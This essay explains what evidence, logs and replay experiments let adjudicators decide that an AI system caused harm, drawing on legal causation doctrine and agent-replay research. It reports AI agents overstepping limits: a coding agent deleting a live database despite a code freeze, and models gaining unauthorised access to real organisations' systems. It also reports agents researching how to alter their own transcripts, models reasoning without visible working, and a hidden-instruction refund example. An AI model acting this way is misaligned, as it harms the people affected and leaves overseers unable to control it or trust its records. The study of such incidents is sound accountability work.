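# What evidence and logging would let adjudicators decide that an AI system caused harm

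## What an adjudicator has to find

When a person claims that an artificial intelligence system harmed them, an *adjudicator* decides whether it did. The adjudicator may be a judge, an arbitrator, a commissioner or a claims officer. The claim may concern a chatbot's bad advice, a scan that diagnostic software misread, or a welfare payment that stopped after an automated assessment. The defendant is usually the provider, which builds or supplies the system, or the deployer, which uses it on other people or offers it to them, and often it is both.

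Software processes many people's cases, so these claims tend to arrive in large numbers. The Dutch government promised €30,000 to each family that its tax authority had wrongly accused of childcare-benefit fraud, after a scandal in which an algorithm had helped to select families for checks. An adjudicator with thousands of claims has to establish the same facts for each one as an adjudicator with a single claim, but has far less time to do it.

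### Four findings

The claim "the AI caused my harm" contains four assertions, and evidence that settles one of them can be useless for another. In an invented case, a public agency uses an AI system to assess whether people should keep receiving a benefit. The agency refuses to renew one woman's benefit, and she goes two months without payments, falls behind on her rent and loses her flat.

The adjudicator first needs to know which system acted on this woman, and which version. The best evidence is an exposure record, which shows that a given version of a system affected a given person at a given time. In her case, that might be a log entry with her file number, the date and a version identifier. Failing that, a deployment history might show which version the agency was running that week. Her refusal letter proves that the agency turned her down, but probably proves nothing about the software.

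The adjudicator next has to find what the system put out or did. An assessment system may produce a score, a recommendation or the text of a letter. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling software tools, and then acts on the results. It may also have queried an income database or closed the claimant's file. Evidence for this finding includes stored outputs, logs of those actions and anything the claimant kept herself.

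The third finding is whether that behaviour produced the harmful event, here the refusal, and which part of the system was responsible. A caseworker might have refused her on other grounds without looking at the system's score. The system includes the model, the instructions the agency wrote, the documents and data the software fetched, and the cut-off score below which a case fails. Different companies may be responsible for different parts. The useful evidence comes largely from experiments or comparisons, such as re-running her recorded case with one element changed or comparing the results of two versions. Evidence from the model's internal computations may also help.

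Last, the adjudicator has to decide whether the refusal caused the injury. Most of the evidence for this is outside the software, in bank statements, the landlord's correspondence and medical files. If the landlord had already given her notice in the month before the refusal, her claim for the lost flat could fail even if the first three findings were in her favour.

Courts are familiar with a similar division of labour from cases about toxic substances. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), part of a manual for American judges, separates the study of how much of a substance reached a person, what a dose does and by what mechanism, and whether disease becomes more common in exposed populations. For an AI system, version logs, controlled re-runs and comparisons of refusal rates roughly correspond to these three kinds of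 study. AI systems are easier to test in one respect, because an engineer can run the same file through the same software a thousand times if someone kept both, while toxicologists cannot ethically dose people with a suspected poison.

### Proof, cause and fault

Under the usual civil standard, the balance of probabilities, an adjudicator finds a fact if it is more likely than not. English law has only this one civil standard, according to 4BC's *Re B (Children)*, a barristers' note on a 2008 House of Lords decision, and considering how probable an event was to begin with is a matter of common sense within it. In that decision, *In re B (Children) (Care Proceedings)*, Lord Hoffmann described fact-finding as a binary system in which "the only values are 0 and 1", so an adjudicator cannot find that something might have happened. If the adjudicator remains in doubt, the side that bears the burden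 of proof, which is the claimant in most civil claims, loses on that fact.

Because the rule applies to each fact separately, a claimant can win even when the claim as a whole is probably false. Suppose a claim needs four independent findings, and the evidence makes each one 70% likely. The claimant has proved each finding and so wins, although the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A claimant who proves three findings beyond serious doubt still loses if the fourth is only 45% likely.

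The ordinary test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the conduct complained of, known as but-for causation. The U.S. Supreme Court (2020), in the employment case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, described it as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. In the court's example, one driver runs a red light, the other fails to signal a turn, and the collision would not have happened without both. A defendant therefore does not disprove but-for causation merely by pointing to another contributing factor. In the invented benefits case, the adjudicator has to apply the test twice, to decide whether the agency would have refused the woman without the system's faulty behaviour and whether she would have kept her flat without the refusal.

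The but-for test goes wrong when several causes were each enough on their own. The agency might, for example, have bought screening tools from two companies, both of which wrongly flagged the woman. If either flag was enough to trigger a refusal, then on a strict but-for test neither company caused it, because she would have been refused even without that company's flag. But Anglo-American courts consistently impose liability when each of two culpable defendants did something sufficient for the harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The UK Supreme Court faced a different problem in 2021, when insurers relied on the but-for test in a dispute over business-interruption insurance during the Covid-19 pandemic. The judges called the test "sometimes inadequate", Insurance Times reported, and a policyholder needed to show only one case of the disease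 within the radius set by the policy. That ruling concerned insurance contracts and does not automatically apply to injury claims.

Courts treat failures to act differently, which matters for software because many complaints about it concern a missing test or warning. Suppose a provider never warned of a defect, and the deployer had long since stopped reading the provider's warnings. Either failure alone was enough to allow the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of the cases, courts mostly hold neither party liable in this situation, even where each had a legal duty to act.

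Anglo-American law requires proximate cause as well as but-for causation. This second requirement excludes harms whose connection to the conduct is too remote, coincidental or strange, and scholars dispute whether it is a question of fact or of policy. The most important rule here is that a later human act can break the causal chain, but only if the person acts voluntarily, independently of the defendant and with serious culpability, which usually means intention and sometimes recklessness. Ordinary negligence is not enough. A caseworker who signs the woman's refusal after a careless glance at the file therefore probably doesn't break the chain. A caseworker who signs hundreds of refusals a day without opening any file comes closer to breaking it. The woman's own fragility would not help the defendant either, because a victim's existing weakness, however abnormal, does not break the chain.

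Scientists and lawyers also distinguish whether something can cause a type of harm from whether it did so in a particular person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) calls the first general causation and the second specific causation, and explains that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, addresses general causation. A large study can establish that a chemical raises the rate of a cancer without establishing whose cancers it caused. Similarly, statistics on an AI system's decisions can establish that the system raises the rate of a harm without establishing which people it harmed.

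Fault is a separate question from causation. It concerns whether the provider or deployer did less than the law required, for instance by releasing a version without testing it. A company can take proper care and still cause harm. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove fault but must still prove causation. Even when fault and causation are both proved, courts occasionally, though inconsistently, refuse liability because the harm depended on the defendant's act but not on what made the act blameworthy. For example, if the agency skipped a test that would have found nothing, its carelessness did not affect the woman, even if its software harmed her.

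### Deciding many claims together

A mass-claims body is a commission, fund or settlement programme that decides very many similar claims under common rules. International ones arise when many parties suffer losses from "the same historic event or diplomatic crisis", according to Holtzmann's *Mass Claims Processes* (2003), which counts at least ten since 1980, with an estimated 4.5 million claims. Governments set them up mainly because hearing cases one by one is slow and expensive. *Mass Claims Processes under Public International Law* (Giroud and Moss, 2024) gives the example of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which dates from 1981. The tribunal resolved most of some 850 large commercial and bank claims within a decade, but it never found an effective way to deal with about 2,800 small ones, and after a few test cases the two governments settled those for a lump sum. Later bodies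 relied much more on common procedures and computers, and the largest, the UN Compensation Commission, resolved 2.6 million claims. This approach requires design choices that an ordinary court seldom has to make. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Mass Claims Processes* lists among them what standard of proof to apply, how to divide the work between arbitrators and staff, and how to use computer technology.

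### What is particular to AI systems

Some of the difficulty arises because many AI systems pick their outputs partly at random. The same file may lead to a refusal on one run and an approval on the next. What the system would have done otherwise is then a frequency, say 30 refusals in 100 runs, while the but-for test requires a yes or a no. Removing the randomness does not entirely solve the problem. Two models can be equally accurate across a population and still disagree about one person, so the fact that a better model would have approved her is weaker evidence than it looks.

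A provider can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or telling the deployer. An adjudicator who knows that the agency used the system in March may therefore not know which model it used. The chain of suppliers makes this harder to establish. One company trains a model, another adapts it for welfare work, a third supplies income data, and the agency writes the instructions and sets the cut-off. Each holds part of the record and has a reason to blame the others. Caseworkers then approve or override the output, and claimants appeal, give up or borrow money. The parties may dispute whether each of these acts contributed to the harm.

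Perhaps the hardest part is that the claimant must prove her case with evidence the defendant holds. When teachers in Houston challenged an algorithm that rated their performance, they could not check their own scores because the vendor treated its method as a trade secret. A claimant who has been refused a benefit is in much the same position. The parties she is accusing hold the logs that would help her, and may also decide how long to keep them. Legal systems differ a good deal in how they respond when such records are missing. An expert examination of the software could also easily cost more than the benefit in dispute.

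### The invented benefits case in numbers

The woman in the invented case is one of many claimants. For some years the agency used version A of its assessment system, which refused 10% of applicants. It then switched to version B, which assessed 150,000 people and refused 24,000 of them, or 16%. The 150,000 were comparable to the earlier applicants and the rules on who qualifies had not changed, so the agency would have expected version A to refuse 15,000 of them. All 24,000 people whom version B refused now claim compensation on the ground that the agency replaced version A with version B.

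Chance does not explain the difference. If every applicant had faced an independent 10% risk of refusal, the total would typically have differed from 15,000 by little more than a hundred, but it rose by 9,000. This is about as strong as statistical evidence of general causation can be. It shows that version B could, and did, produce additional refusals. The adjudicator still has to decide whether anyone was at fault and what harm each refused applicant suffered as a result.

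The adjudicator also knows that there were about 9,000 extra refusals, but not whose they were. Every claimant has an authentic refusal from the same version of the same system. Taken alone, the two rates suggest that the change caused fewer than half of the 24,000 refusals. The probability of causation, the chance that a given claimant would otherwise have escaped the harm, therefore falls short of the balance of probabilities for every claimant. If the adjudicator applies that standard to each claimant using only these figures, all 24,000 lose, including the roughly 9,000 whom version A would have approved. If the adjudicator awards everyone full compensation, the agency pays about 15,000 people for refusals that it would have expected to issue anyway.

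## Testing by replay whether the AI system's behaviour caused the event

To apply the but-for test, an adjudicator considers what would have happened if one thing had been different. In most disputes the adjudicator can only reason about the answer, but with software an engineer can sometimes test it. An engineer with a full record of what the system did can restore it to an earlier state, change one element and let it continue from there. Engineers call this replay, and it can help show whether the system's behaviour produced the harmful event and which part of the system was responsible. If the records are gone, investigators can use the weaker method of rebuilding the incident from reports and observing what AI models do in it.

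### How a replay works

Replay needs a record of the trajectory, the sequence of model calls, tool calls and retrievals that produced one outcome. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses trajectories from a simulated online retailer, where AI agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The software restores the retailer's systems to their state just before a chosen step by re-executing every earlier action and checking that each result matches the record exactly. It then swaps the agent's next action for a different one, shows the agent the result and lets it continue without further intervention. A program then compares the retailer's final books with what the task required, down to the cent. Because the agent may choose differently each time, Canale and Soulis ran every continuation five times.

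They also ran five continuations with the agent's original action put back at the same step. This placebo is necessary because agents often recover on a second attempt. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps with the original action in place, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An investigator who skipped the placebo would credit those recoveries to the correction being tested. The effect of a change is therefore the success rate with the change minus the success rate with the placebo.

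In one case, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. With a better email at step 43, the agent succeeded in five out of five continuations, against one out of five with the original email. Making the agent look up a particular order at step 34 also helped, with three successes against none. Changing a refund amount at step 42 reduced successes to none, from three out of five with the placebo. These samples are small, however. With five runs each, three successes against none would turn up about one time in twelve even if looking up the order made no difference.

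Canale and Soulis used this procedure to test how well AI models investigate failures. They gave 13 models the full record of 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and asked each model for a single corrective action per run. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). For five of the runs, no model's correction worked. Canale and Soulis included only failures that recurred on fresh attempts and rarely corrected themselves on replay, so the sample was not typical. A claimant's harm may well have come from a failure that would not recur, and replay would provide less evidence in such a case.

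A successful repair does not always identify the cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can save the run, and they count both answers as right. The but-for test also allows an event to have several causes, but almost anything that might have prevented the event will pass it. A phone call from a caseworker to the woman in the invented benefits case might have prevented the refusal of her claim, but nobody would say that the missing call caused it. The engineer must therefore change the element that the claimant complains of, and replace it with what proper conduct would have supplied. Replacing an out-of-date income record with the correct one tests the data supplier's part in the refusal. Replacing version B of the system with version A tests the agency's decision to switch.

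### Which step made the difference

If several companies supplied parts of a system, the adjudicator may need to know which step in the trajectory was responsible. Reading the transcript is a poor way to find out. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that when AI models read failed trajectories and named the step at fault, the best accuracy on one standard test was about 14%. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to grant the request, issues the refund and sends the customer a courteous message. The refund step appears to be at fault, but it only carries out a decision the agent had already made.

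With Shah's tool, an investigator can have the same model make the decision at one step again, force a particular action, replace what a tool returned, edit the text given to the model, or swap in another model from that point on. The first is the basic test. If the outcome changes, it was sensitive to that step. But the model also makes every later decision again, so a step that had no effect can appear to matter only because the re-run repeats a later step that did.

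Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, deals with this by separating three measures. Each compares the recorded outcome with the average outcome after the model has decided again at one step:

- For the marginal effect, all later steps decide afresh, with new random numbers.
- For the effect with recorded randomness held fixed, later steps respond to the change but use the random numbers they drew in the original run.
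- For the direct effect, every later step repeats the action in the record, whatever has changed before it.

Holding the randomness fixed comes closest to the but-for test, because it changes one thing and keeps everything else, including luck, as it was.

Mahale uses an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1, to show how the measures differ. The first three steps are coin flips, but only the second, a retrieval, affects the fourth step or the outcome. The fourth step is a tool call that copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

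| Step | Marginal effect | Effect with recorded randomness held fixed | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (inert) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Second (retrieval, decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Third (inert) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The marginal measure gives the useless first step the same score as the decisive retrieval. Re-running either one gives the retrieval and the tool call new random numbers, so the outcome averages one half instead of 1. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so no number of repetitions would separate them. With the recorded randomness held fixed, re-running the first step has zero effect. Re-running the retrieval still gives −0.50, because it returns 0 half the time and the tool call copies it. The retrieval's direct effect is half as large, because measuring it keeps the tool call at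 1 whatever the retrieval returns.

The better measure can also miss the decisive step. On about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. Changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 on those runs changes the tool call from 0 to 1, so the outcome stays at one half and the measured effect is zero, even though the retrieval's direct effect is 0.25 in size. The effects cancel exactly only because Mahale gave the two steps equal weight, deliberately choosing the worst case for the measure. Even so, a defendant cannot clear its component by pointing to a zero from a single trajectory.

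A step's measured effect can also be zero because the model makes the same choice every time an engineer re-runs that step. The outcome then never changes, however important the step was. Mahale calls this the absence of a measurement. The engineer could get a measurement by forcing a different action at that step. A weakness of the direct effect is that it can rest on events the system would seldom produce. In Mahale's chain, for example, the tool call would have stayed the same only one time in ten when the retrieval changed.

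Two sensible investigators can also name different steps because they are answering different questions. Shah locates the cause at the step where the outcome became inevitable, defined as the latest step where deciding again still measurably changes the outcome. Another investigator might look for the step whose own action had the largest effect. Mahale applied both rules to 60 runs of the four-step chain. Shah's rule picked the tool call in all 60 runs, but the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them when randomness was held fixed. The rules disagreed because the tool call had a 10% chance of reversing the retrieval, so deciding again there could still change the outcome slightly. If the tool call had copied the retrieval perfectly, both rules would have picked the retrieval.

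In the invented benefits case, the retrieval might be an out-of-date income record from one company, and the tool call might be another company's software closing the woman's file. An expert who doesn't state which question the replay answered has in effect chosen a defendant for the adjudicator. Mahale's results come from artificial chains, not a deployed system, but if the rules give different results for a chain of four steps, they could easily do so for a chain of sixty.

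In one of Shah's test cases, harm occurs only if two steps both go wrong, and each has a 30% chance of going wrong again when the model re-decides it. If the other step has already gone wrong, a mistake at this one raises the chance of harm from 30% to 100%, or 70 points. If the other step is still undecided, the mistake raises it from 9% to 30%, or 21 points. Counting 70 points for each step would attribute 140% of the harm to them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages the two figures and gives each step 45.5 points. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45. Such a split might help an adjudicator divide damages between two companies, although Shah checked it only on small models with planted causes, and the tools in the demonstrations were mock-ups.

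Replay is harder to interpret when one agent would have acted as a backup for another. Suppose one agent makes a harmful payment that a second agent would have made if the first had not. Removing the first agent on replay doesn't prevent the payment, because the second agent makes it instead. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of AI agents, would hold the second agent to its recorded inaction, so that the first agent's effect becomes visible. This doesn't help when both causes operated, as in the earlier invented example of two screening tools that each wrongly flagged the woman, because removing either tool alone would leave the outcome unchanged. *HANSARD* would therefore also compare the effect of removing all the agents at once with the sum of their separate effects. It would report a null result as "no cause found" among the combinations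 tested, not as exoneration.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

All of these measures need repeated runs because a model's outputs are partly random. Much of this randomness is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, and the software picks one partly at random. Engineers can switch off this random choice by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but the outputs still vary.

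Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

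The same request can produce different text because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the order of the additions depends on how many requests there are. A tiny difference in a total can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. The text that the software wrote about a benefit claimant could therefore depend on how busy the server was. With modified software that keeps the order fixed, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds to process a batch of requests that normally took 26.

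*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model's outputs also change with the number and version of the processors it runs on. The effect is largest in models that reason at length before answering, where an early rounding difference can lead to different reasoning. A replay two years later on newer machines therefore doesn't exactly reproduce the original system, even if the provider kept the model.

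Before testing any change, an engineer should run the recorded case many times with nothing altered and see how often the recorded outcome recurs. Mahale's rule is to disregard any effect smaller than the variation between these unaltered runs. The remaining error depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs each of the altered and unaltered cases, and outcomes near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 1,000 runs each, the margin falls to about 4 points. Extra runs do not correct for a mismatch between the original equipment and the equipment used for the replay.

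In the invented benefits case, suppose the agency kept both versions of the software and the woman's file exactly as the software received it. Engineers run her file 100 times through each version. In this example, also with invented figures, version B refuses her 90 times and version A refuses her 30 times. Version A would therefore have approved her about 70% of the time. The probability of causation may differ from 70% because the same random factors might affect both versions. It lies between 67% and 78%, depending on how much their randomness overlaps. Sampling error widens that range but leaves it above one half. Based on the refusal rates for all applicants, her probability of causation was only 37.5%, and she would have lost on the balance of probabilities. Another claimant, whose file version B refused 95 times and version A 93 times, would have a probability of causation of at most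 about 7%.

### Replication when there are no logs

Often nobody kept the trajectory, or the defendant will not release it. An investigator can then rebuild the incident from reports and run AI agents in it, with and without the suspected cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this with a system they call ROGUE-AI. They collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents and built 108 replications of 96 of them. Nearly every replication had a matched control, a second copy of the environment with only the hazard blamed in the report removed.

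In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a business called SaaStr, although the user had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was to change anything. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The report attributed it to the agent's development work and the live site sharing a database. Wang and colleagues built a small software project in which a user reports a broken search function. If an agent fixes the search and then runs the project's tests, as a programmer normally would, the tests rebuild a table in the shared database and wipe 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

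The comparison depends on how closely the two copies match, and Wang and colleagues checked this in several ways. A script written to act recklessly had to cause the harm in the incident version and never in the control. Software compared the two versions' files, tools and prompts to confirm that they differed only in the hazard. A model from a different vendor reviewed whether ordinary work on the task would lead an agent to the hazard, and the builders could not add any pressure or prohibition that the report didn't mention. After each session, a program inspected the files and records to determine whether harm had occurred.

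Across all the replications, agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, against at most 1% in the controls. Wang and colleagues also say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, but they count a replication as reproduced if a single session ends in harm. The five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and 16 more succeeded after the researchers allowed extra turns, restored missing product details or made similar changes. On a stricter statistical comparison with the controls, the results for the five current models supported the blamed cause in 32 replications. The 89% therefore shows mainly that most of the reports describe a mistake some model can make.

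A hazard can be the cause of harm on the balance of probabilities even if it leads to harm in only 18% or 33% of sessions. The adjudicator already knows that harm occurred and has to decide whether the hazard caused it. If harm follows in 18% of sessions with the hazard and 1% without it, then about 17 of every 18 harmful sessions with the hazard would not have been harmful without it. In the Replit replication, none of the 15 control sessions had a deletion, which is compatible with a true deletion rate of up to about 20% without the shared database. Even at that rate, the shared database would account for more than half of the deletions.

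But this reasoning holds only if the original event resembled the replication. The replication cannot show that SaaStr's database really was shared, that the agent ran the tests or that nobody else deleted the records. In legal terms, it is evidence of general causation, while specific causation needs evidence from the event itself, such as the chief executive's confirmation that the agent deleted the data. News reports are an unreliable source for these facts. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, and they found one headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of Swedish television where the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. A replication of the reported deletion might have succeeded without showing what caused the actual loss.

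Small differences in the reconstruction can also change the result. When another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two sets agreed in only six cases on whether the incident recurred. Wang and colleagues ran the Replit replication in two commercial coding products instead of their own test software. Neither product caused harm in its three sessions, and in both the model asked for permission first. Three sessions are too few to rule out even a 50% rate of harm. Still, a defendant could fairly ask whether a claimant's expert had tested the product or only the model inside it.

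A failed replication is weak evidence for the defendant. The researchers never reproduced the harm in 12 of the 108 cases. In seven of those, the reports described the destructive command but little of the conversation and tool outputs that led up to it, so the researchers had to guess the rest. A claimant without logs may lack the same information through no fault of her own.

### What replaying the 2026 incidents taught investigators

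Some investigators have the full record. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. For three incidents, Anthropic's researchers cut the transcripts at chosen points, edited the evidence the model saw and let it continue, often with a second model simulating replies from outside systems.

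Partial evidence that its target was real changed what Claude Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. When researchers added such evidence at one point in the model's record, the share of continuations that acknowledged the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the share that took the harmful course stayed at about 45%. When told outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original course of action, but in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In July, Anthropic had said, based largely on the models' visible reasoning, that they appeared to believe their targets were part of the exercise. It has since withdrawn that explanation.

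These experiments can help an adjudicator decide whether a missing warning would have made a difference. Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were within the scope of the task. Claude Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The wording of a warning also matters. In replications that reliably caused harm, Wang and colleagues added a note naming the hazard and its consequence after each tool output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in one session out of 40. With a placebo note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the harm rate stayed at 83% or more in all five models. A claimant who alleges a missing warning should therefore specify the warning's wording and where it would have appeared.

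Replay may also fail to find any single cause. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, stopped each at the first harmful step and had the same model choose again, with one edit at a time. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the rate of harm by at least half. In 42 of the other 90, the model kept taking the harmful step even with the hazard stated in the tool output immediately before it.

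In one of Anthropic's results, an internal research model broke off its attack when it identified its surroundings as real, but it carried on in most of the re-runs. An investigator with only the original record would have judged the model too favourably. A defendant could likewise be judged too harshly if the only recorded run was one in which its system did harm that it would usually avoid. Replays also need to use the version that acted, because later versions may behave differently. In a simulated rebuild of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

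Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's researchers place less trust in edited transcripts than in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions. The simulated replies are imperfect, and when a continuation starts halfway through a transcript, the earlier misconduct remains in the model's context and may encourage further misconduct.

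*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine security test. The institute's security team noticed on 28 July 2026 because of unusual data transfers out of its research systems. That evidence did not depend on anything the agents wrote about themselves. AISI's second post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, examines why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. Both AISI and Anthropic had tested the models without some of the usual safeguards, so these incidents are a poor guide to how the same models behave in ordinary products. A replay for a claimant needs to include the safeguards that were in place when the harm occurred.

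In Anthropic's rebuild of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true of the rebuild. A model that recognises a replay may not behave as it would in a live system. Unaltered runs provide a partial check. If they seldom reproduce the recorded action, the edited runs are probably poor evidence about the original event too.

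## What a model's internals and stated reasoning can prove

Replay can show that a corrected income record would have changed a refusal, but not how the model got from the record to the refusal. It is also hard to use when the suspected cause lies in the model's training. The parties may then offer evidence about the model itself: the reasoning it wrote down, its later answers to questions, or an expert's analysis of its internal computations. They might use this evidence to argue that the system relied on a particular fact, that it registered a danger before it acted, or that a defect came from particular training data.

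### Reasoning written at the time

Many language models work through a problem in text before they answer or act. This reasoning is written at the time of the decision, and anyone can read it. If the model wrote that the woman's income record looked two years old and then recommended refusing her, the adjudicator has good evidence that the model detected the record's age, but whether the age affected the recommendation is a separate question.

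*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties of such text. The text is legible if a person can follow it, has coverage if it contains all the reasoning the model needed, and is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that led to the answer. The paper proposes measures for only legibility and coverage. A clear and complete argument for refusing the woman could therefore score well on both even if something else decided her case.

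Testing faithfulness takes more than a single transcript, because researchers have to change something and compare the effect on the text with the effect on the behaviour. In Anthropic's replays of its 2026 incidents, evidence that a target was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. If the belief stated in the text had been driving the model's actions, those should have changed too.

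An omission from a model's written reasoning is even weaker evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes. A decision on a benefit claim may need much less reasoning than that, so a text that never mentions the woman's nationality doesn't prove that the model ignored it.

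Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. They still struggled with this in March 2026, judging by the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By December, 凤凰网 reports, AISI's tests showed that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content on request, although they could seldom do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models explicitly told to omit something, and has no figures for ordinary use. An adjudicator should therefore check whether the deployer instructed the model to leave anything out.

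How far adjudicators can trust a model's written reasoning depends on how the developer trained the version that acted. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that training a model to produce reasoning that looks good could make that reasoning less faithful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic text prediction improves a model's unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase its control over its written reasoning. The paper calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for oversight as models improve. Extra training may partly reverse this trend. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their own output. This helped in all three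 models whose reasoning other training had made less informative. A provider's test results for the version that acted are therefore more relevant than general findings about visible reasoning.

The text may also have been altered. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post on the investigation, that the agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed others that were harder to detect.

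The deployer often never had the full text of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies make available, reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. A summary can add errors of its own, so a claimant should ask the provider for the original.

Visible reasoning is still useful, particularly if it contains something damaging. AISI sees value in it when a task needs long reasoning, because the model then has more difficulty working without writing it out. Pages of working from an agent that spent an hour on a file are therefore better evidence than two sentences a model writes before giving a score.

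### The model's later account

An investigator can also ask the model afterwards why it acted as it did. The model generates its answer as new text from the transcript and the question, so the answer may be no more than a plausible reading of the transcript, and a leading question may produce a different one. Anthropic's researchers gave some weight to such answers in their investigation, but they could compare the answers with replays.

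The model that acted also has to be available for questioning. Henry reports that METR could not question the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Investigators could question a newer version instead, but that version took no part in the decision.

An adjudicator can treat the model's account of its decision as a hypothesis to test. If the model's stated reason for refusing a woman is her missed appointments, an engineer can delete them from her file and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. The engineer can also ask for the reason fifty times in different wordings and count how often the answer changes. Without checks like these, nobody can estimate how often such accounts are wrong.

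### Dividing up a simple score

Some systems are much simpler than a language model. In a variation on the invented case, the agency uses a points system with no randomness. Everyone starts with 60 points and loses four for each missed appointment and one for each €100 of recorded monthly income. The agency refuses anyone with fewer than 37 points. The woman has missed three appointments and has a recorded monthly income of €1,500, so she scores 33 and is refused.

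A feature attribution divides a score among the inputs by comparing the person with some reference. Compared with the average applicant, who has missed one appointment and earns €1,200, the woman lost eight points for appointments and three for income. Compared with the average applicant in her own town, who has missed two appointments and earns €900, she lost four points for appointments and six for income. Both calculations are correct, but they give different main reasons for her refusal. The arithmetic has no error rate here, so the only uncertainty is in the choice of reference. Attributions for more complicated models also depend on a reference, and software often has to estimate them by sampling, which adds error.

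The but-for test doesn't require an attribution. If the woman's true income was €1,000, she should have scored 38 and kept her benefit. The wrong record was a but-for cause of the refusal, whatever share of the score an expert assigns to income. Attributions are more useful earlier, for finding the inputs worth checking.

### Reading a language model's computations

A language model processes text through many layers of calculation. The intermediate results, called activations, are long lists of numbers, so there is no short list of points to inspect. Engineers can train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to detect a particular kind of information in the activations. For the invented case, they could run files with current and out-of-date income records through the model and train the probe to tell the two apart. A positive result on the woman's file would suggest that the activations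 contained information that her income record was out of date. That might help the agency if she complains of a missing warning, because a model that already had this information might have refused her even with a warning.

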